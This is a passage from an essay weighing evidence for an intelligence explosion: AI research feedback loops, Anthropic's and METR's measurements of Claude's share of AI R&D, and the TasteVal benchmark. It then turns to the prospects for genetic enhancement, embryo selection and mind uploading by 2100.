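Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong that effect has to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, and calculate that each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop is therefore too weak at present, though they think it is getting stronger.

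This need not conflict with a *k* of 0.39, because the two estimates describe different stages. The 0.39 applies if AI does all the research, so that better AI means a proportionately better workforce, whereas the 9% describes engineers who still do much of the work themselves. *k* could be negative now and positive later.

It could also turn negative again. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change as research runs into shortages, which would produce a spurt of growth instead of an endless explosion. If the feedback loop is weak enough, progress would slow down even if machines did all the research, contrary to what Good expected.

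### Scarce chips and slow experiments

One shortage can stop the loop even if everything else improves. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half a hundred times faster, the project still takes 50.5% of its original time, so research is only about twice as fast. Speeding up that half another hundredfold would add almost nothing. Thorstad similarly notes that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole can speed up at most tenfold.

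Limited computing power causes the same problem. Large experiments take up chips that a company could otherwise use to run artificial researchers or train its next model, and better software alone doesn't increase the supply of chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario, taken from an Anthropic report, in which AI does all the work of improving itself and only computing power limits the pace. Even in that scenario, the limit might be tight.

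The best way to reduce the time spent waiting for experiments is to need fewer of them. If AI in the example also chose its experiments well enough to halve the waiting, the project would take 0.25 + 0.005 of its original time, making research almost four times as fast. Genewein and colleagues mention this possibility. Researchers can test whether AI has such judgement.

They discuss other obstacles that more chips might not remove. AI needs a reliable signal of whether a change has improved it, and nobody knows how to provide one for general abilities beyond the human level. Without it, a system could spend many rounds getting better at a faulty test. Another possible obstacle is the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can't form really new ones. They suggest that an AI trained only on writing from before Newton would be very unlikely to discover general relativity. AI has since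 solved a Millennium Prize problem, so it can at least go well beyond published results in mathematics, where it can check its own proofs.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind agree with Thorstad about most of these obstacles, but they disagree about what to assume while nobody knows how serious the obstacles are. Thorstad thinks one bottleneck is enough to slow an intelligence explosion, so anyone who predicts one has to show that every bottleneck can be overcome. Genewein and colleagues list a possible remedy for each and conclude that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out". Thorstad could accept this weak claim, since he doesn't say that an explosion is physically impossible.

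### How much research Claude does at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published three kinds of measurement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of them estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
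2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model graded the tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. A person still supervises the work that Claude leads, so the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks.

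Claude was grading Claude's contribution, so it may have overrated AI's part in the work, which would make the 26% too high. A constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise, though. The rise can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%.

The 26% is a share of the work, so it also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If it were a share of researchers' time, and Claude now did all of that work instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude helps with most of the other work too, so the real figure could be higher.

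In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI. On that reading, progress would have been 1.18 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI multiplied it by about 1.6, which agrees quite well with Anthropic's estimate.

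METR's estimate is also very uncertain. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR found that AI was mostly speeding up human researchers and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did so because the details could help its competitors.

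### TasteVal

In *TasteVal* (2026), Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research tested whether AI can choose experiments well, a skill they call experimental taste. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The AI under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, so the tested AI's programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

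They also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coding assistant and the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needs 20 hours, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03. The multiplier had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar trend in an internal test, where Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real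 projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

This bears on the shortage of experiments, because a researcher who needs half as much computing for the same result can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. It is probably the best public evidence that AI could ease that shortage. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final scores, they found no acceleration, which looks much less like an explosion. Measured against the expert's score, the final scores had doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

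Both trends can hold at once. With a multiplier of 2.3, a model matches the expert's final result after about 17 hours, and it may then improve only a little in the remaining 23. Recent models reach the level of a good human much sooner than earlier models did, but the margin by which they surpass it is still growing at the old rate. An intelligence explosion would require models to keep improving beyond that level.

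The study also found no sign of invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs didn't contain one either. But the humans didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Perhaps nobody invents much in 40 hours on one chip, in which case the test can't show whether AI would invent more with more time.

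The problems were also easier to judge than most research because each came with a quick, reliable score. When the score was withheld on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by roughly half, though with only four problems this could be chance. The models never had to decide which problems were worth solving. They were also worse than the strongest human experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts measured how much a result varies between identical runs, whereas one of the best models rarely repeated an experiment.

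Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing models of AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the chance that better taste alone sets off an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that the three-month doublings continue and that AI gets better at choosing problems just as fast, which nobody has measured.

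The other model, by Cunningham and colleagues, had left taste out. With taste included, the feedback loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The last stretch of automation may therefore matter more than the whole rise from 1% to 26%.

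### Telling acceleration from steady progress

AI progress has already sped up once for reasons other than AI-led research. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research even in February 2026, so AI-led research can't explain a change in 2024.

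A single increase in speed is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop. The lengths of several successive doublings would tell us more. If the first takes 12 months, the possibilities look like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A single doubling of speed | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Acceleration, with *k* = 0.3 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
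| Fading progress, with *k* = −0.3 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |

After two doublings, the single jump looks more alarming than the real acceleration. Distinguishing them takes at least three doublings, and possibly more because measurements of AI capability are rough. METR's figure of 1.9 would fit either row. If METR measured again a year later and found Anthropic still progressing at 1.9 times its old speed, a single jump would be the better explanation. A figure of 3 or 4 would favour acceleration, unless something else had changed.

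It is hard to tell how much AI is speeding up its own improvement, because computing power is usually growing at the same time. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to Genewein and colleagues, and this would speed up progress even if AI did no research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration as faster progress with human labour and computing power held fixed. No company will hold its computing power fixed for an experiment, so researchers have to estimate how much the growth in computing power contributes and subtract that from the total speed-up.

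Companies could make this much easier to judge by disclosing the three things Cunningham and colleagues most want to know: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If the gain in research productivity per point of capability rose from 9% to above 15%, they would conclude that the loop had become self-sustaining. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic likewise says that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. TasteVal comes closer than most, and the thing to watch is whether its final scores start to double faster than every 14.6 months.

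Even a clear acceleration on these measures might not spread beyond AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that affect the economy, and the narrow abilities could improve much faster. Chalmers worried about this gap when he separated programming from everything else. To tell whether an intelligence explosion was also becoming a Singularity, one would also have to look at how quickly new drugs, factories and machines were appearing.

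## Evidence on genetic enhancement and mind uploading

Some forecasts of a posthuman transition depend on changing or copying humans instead of building AI. Hawking predicted genetically redesigned superhumans, Moravec described mind uploading, and Rees imagined settlers on Mars trying both. Both require biological and laboratory work that is much slower than running software.

### Why intelligence is hard to edit

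Thousands of DNA variants influence intelligence, and nearly all have tiny effects. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues write in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) that a variant linked to a complex trait usually shifts it by less than about 1% of a standard deviation. For IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is less than about 0.15 points per variant, so a gain of 15 points would take more than 100 correct edits.

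Geneticists mostly don't know which variants to edit. They compare many people's DNA to find variants that are more common in people with a given trait. But people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant found this way may only sit near the one that affects the trait. If half of those 100 edits changed the wrong variant, the gain would fall to about 7.5 points, and the useless edits could still do damage.

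Many variants also affect several traits. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes an experiment in which mice with extra copies of one brain gene learned better but were more sensitive to pain. Parents who choose embryos for educational attainment might similarly raise a child's risk of bipolar disorder, a problem that *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* discusses as pleiotropy.

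Editing looks more promising for some diseases. In a model by Visscher and colleagues, ten edits cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and five edits lowered "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations. These results depend on a few variants with unusually large effects, and on the assumption that each edited variant causes the effect attributed to it. To produce superhuman intelligence with so few edits, geneticists would need to find variants with equally large effects on IQ.

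### What embryo selection could add

Parents can already choose among embryos without editing them. A clinic removes a few cells from each embryo five to seven days after fertilisation, as *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes. It then adds up the estimated effects of the embryo's variants to get a polygenic score. In 2019 the statistical geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues estimated that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average with the technology of the time. A simple formula gives similar results:

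average gain in IQ points = *e* × 15 × √(*v*/2)

Here *v* is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score accounts for. It is halved because siblings differ genetically about half as much as unrelated people. The number *e* is how many standard deviations the best embryo's score lies above the average, typically 1.16 with five embryos, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

| Embryos | Gain if the score accounts for 5% | Gain if it accounts for 20% |
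|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 11.9 points |

The table assumes that any of the embryos could become a healthy baby, and that scores predict differences between siblings as well as theory implies. Scores may predict these differences less well, because some parents provide both helpful genes and a helpful home, so a score can partly reflect the home, which siblings share.

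Each additional embryo also adds less to the expected gain. Visscher and colleagues cite a calculation that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation. The formula gives a similar number if the polygenic score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the trait, and just under a thousand if it accounts for 20%.

Laws may prevent even these gains. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) lists Australia, the UK, Italy, Switzerland and France among the countries that allowed embryo selection only to avoid disease.

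### Four generations a century

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose genomes he had edited to make them immune to HIV. He went to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium. A 2020 review by the ethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none that explicitly permitted it. Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of disease variants at once might become technically possible in about 30 years, but consider it highly uncertain whether it will be practical or desirable.

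Over a century, or four generations of 25 years, choosing the best of ten embryos in each generation would add about 15 IQ points with the weaker score in the table and 29 with the stronger one, provided that both parents always come from families that select. The larger gain would raise the average IQ to 129, which roughly the top 3% of people reach today, so the population would still be within the present human range. If only 1% of children gained 15 points, the population's average would rise by 0.15 points.

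Gene editing could produce bigger changes, but it would start later. If it became available in 2055, the first generation of edited children could be born that year and the second in 2080, so the second would be only twenty in 2100.

Human generations can't get much shorter, so Hawking's "ever-increasing" improvement would have to come from larger gains in each generation. Gains of 5, 10, 20 and 40 points would total 75 after four generations, or about a century, with more than half coming from the last. AI developers could complete 400 consecutive three-month training runs in that time. With genetic enhancement, people would have decades to see what was happening and respond. Even Pearce, who looks forward to the change, expects inherited improvements to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and writes that this would be "not a BioSingularity".

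One possible shortcut is to turn cells from a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again. Biologists have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells. If the method worked safely in humans, a laboratory could run several rounds of selection before anyone was born. The resulting child would still need about twenty years to grow up, and the polygenic score might be inaccurate for combinations of variants that no living person has.

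Pearce expects faster change from adults who edit their own genes, because an enhanced adult could start work on the next edit immediately. He mentions devices that might inject genes into 100,000 cells at a time. Treating every neuron in a brain would take 860,000 such batches, and neurons are hard to reach inside the skull. Many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is growing, so editing them in an adult would come too late. Pearce admits that proper trials would take decades.

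AI could help find the right variants and design safer editing tools, which might shorten the 30-year estimate considerably, but the first edited children would still take just as long to grow up. An AI capable of redesigning human intelligence might surpass those children before they left school. Genetic enhancement would then follow superhuman intelligence instead of causing it.

### What it takes to copy a brain

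To upload a particular person, researchers would first have to preserve the brain and then follow Bostrom's three steps:

1. **Preserve** the brain with chemicals and cold so that its structure stays intact. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories, according to *Structural brain preservation*. Memories therefore don't seem to depend on continuous activity.
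2. **Scan** it in enough detail to see synapses, the connections between neurons. Researchers cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick for electron microscopes, or swell it in a gel until light microscopes can show the connections.
3. **Reconstruct** the wiring by tracing every neuron through the images. Software does most of this, and people correct its mistakes.
4. **Simulate** the network, with equations for how each neuron responds and how its connections change as it learns.

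Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to reproduce a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Uploading requires an emulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary.

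The largest complete map covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain presented it on 3 September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026). The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 516,000 times as many as the fly, so mapping one at the same rate per neuron would take about 23 million years of labour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes a Google tool that cuts the work of correcting errors about 80-fold. An 80-fold cut in the total would still leave almost 300,000 years of labour.

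Simulations have reached a much larger scale. The Japanese university UEC (2025) announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, and Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network the size of the human cortex. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself in a simulated body.

| Project | Neurons | Share of 86 billion | Main limitation |
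|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 0.0002% | Shows wiring, not activity |
| Map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex | About 16,000 | 0.00002% | People have fully checked only 104 neurons |
| Fly brain in a simulated body | 139,255 | 0.0002% | Cannot form memories |
| Simulated mouse cortex | Almost 10 million | 0.01% | No complete wiring map exists |
| Network on JUPITER | 20 billion | 23% | No complete wiring map exists |
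| Fudan University's simulated human brain | 86 billion | 100% | Mostly guessed wiring |

Larger brain simulations take less of their detail from real brains. The Fudan team based its model's wiring on an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed. It showed that computers can simulate that many simple neurons, but it didn't copy any person's mind.

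Sceptics of mind uploading often point out that researchers mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986, yet forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated them. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to study than larger ones. The worm's head swings so much that researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once, even when they held it still. This explains the delay, but it also shows that emulation requires knowing how neurons behave as well as how they are wired. Researchers have no way to record every neuron in a human brain.

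### What experts expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. The median answers were a 10% chance of human brain emulation by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. A straight line between the first two dates implies about 30% by 2100. Only 7% to 12% of those contacted replied. One author works for a foundation that studies how to preserve people, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

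Schons is more optimistic. If researchers first succeed with a small animal, he thinks the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The forecasts concern different achievements. The neuroscientists considered a copy whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original brain's, whereas Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains rather than copy one person's.

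The cost of mapping neurons would also have to fall much further. It was about $16,500 per neuron in the first worm project and is about $100 in small animals today, a 165-fold drop in four decades. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping one for around a billion dollars would require a price of one cent per neuron, a further 10,000-fold drop.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computers capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave an 88% chance that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience, but only a 15% chance that they would be the first digital minds, compared with 50% for systems based on machine learning. Brain simulations could arrive after conscious AI, so the 15% is not a forecast of whether uploading will happen. Caviola and Saad also warn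 that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

### How much AI could speed up uploading

AI could take over most of the tracing and much of the modelling, but it would still need tissue and microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post written with help from Claude, estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and at least a thousand workers. Even if AI as capable as people existed tomorrow, the post estimates that uploading would take at least about a year more, since researchers would have to test the process on mice first. Scanning destroys the brain, so a mistake in the scan could be permanent.

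The biggest uncertainty in emulating a brain may be how synapses change over hours and days. Researchers can't observe these changes across a living brain in enough detail, and drugs, hormones and sleep all affect them. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these changes might sound like the original person at first and then slowly develop a different personality.

Early uploads would also be expensive to run. The post's central estimate is that each would need 20,000 powerful AI chips. The forecast it uses is that the world would have the equivalent of about 40 million such chips at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 uploads if they were used for nothing else. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers alone could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. Companies that wanted more intelligence would therefore have little reason to choose uploads.

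### Whether the copy would be you

The neuroscientists in the memory survey gave a median estimate of 40% for the chance that a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if researchers could also record the brain's activity beforehand. Both estimates concern whether the copy would remember and behave like the original, which researchers could in principle test.

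An accurate copy of you wouldn't necessarily be you. If technicians ran one scan on two computers, both copies would have your memories and claim to be you, but they would soon have different experiences. Two separate people can't both be identical to you. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity matters less than people think, and that having someone continue your memories and character could be about as good as ordinary survival, but brain scans can't settle whether he was right.

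Whether a person survives being uploaded could determine how many people volunteer for a procedure that destroys the brain. It matters less to the forecast, because a world run by uploads would have gone through a posthuman transition either way.

### The chances by 2100

Without advanced AI, embryo selection could plausibly raise some children's IQs by a few points this century. A genetic posthuman transition by 2100 looks very unlikely, because only about three generations will be born before then and large-scale editing may come too late for the first. Advanced AI could make the edits larger and available sooner, but the children would still take as long to grow up.

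The neuroscientists' implied 30% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of one faithful upload by 2100. The chance without advanced AI should be lower, since some respondents presumably expected AI to help. If superhuman AI arrived by mid-century, researchers would have decades to build the microscopes and work out how synapses change, and one upload by 2100 might be about as likely as not. Much would then depend on whether preserved brains contain people's memories. A transition is considerably less likely than a single upload, because it would also require that millions of people want uploading and that computers be cheap enough to run the uploads.

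Both routes therefore depend heavily on AI. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up science should also doubt that people will redesign or upload themselves in large numbers this century.
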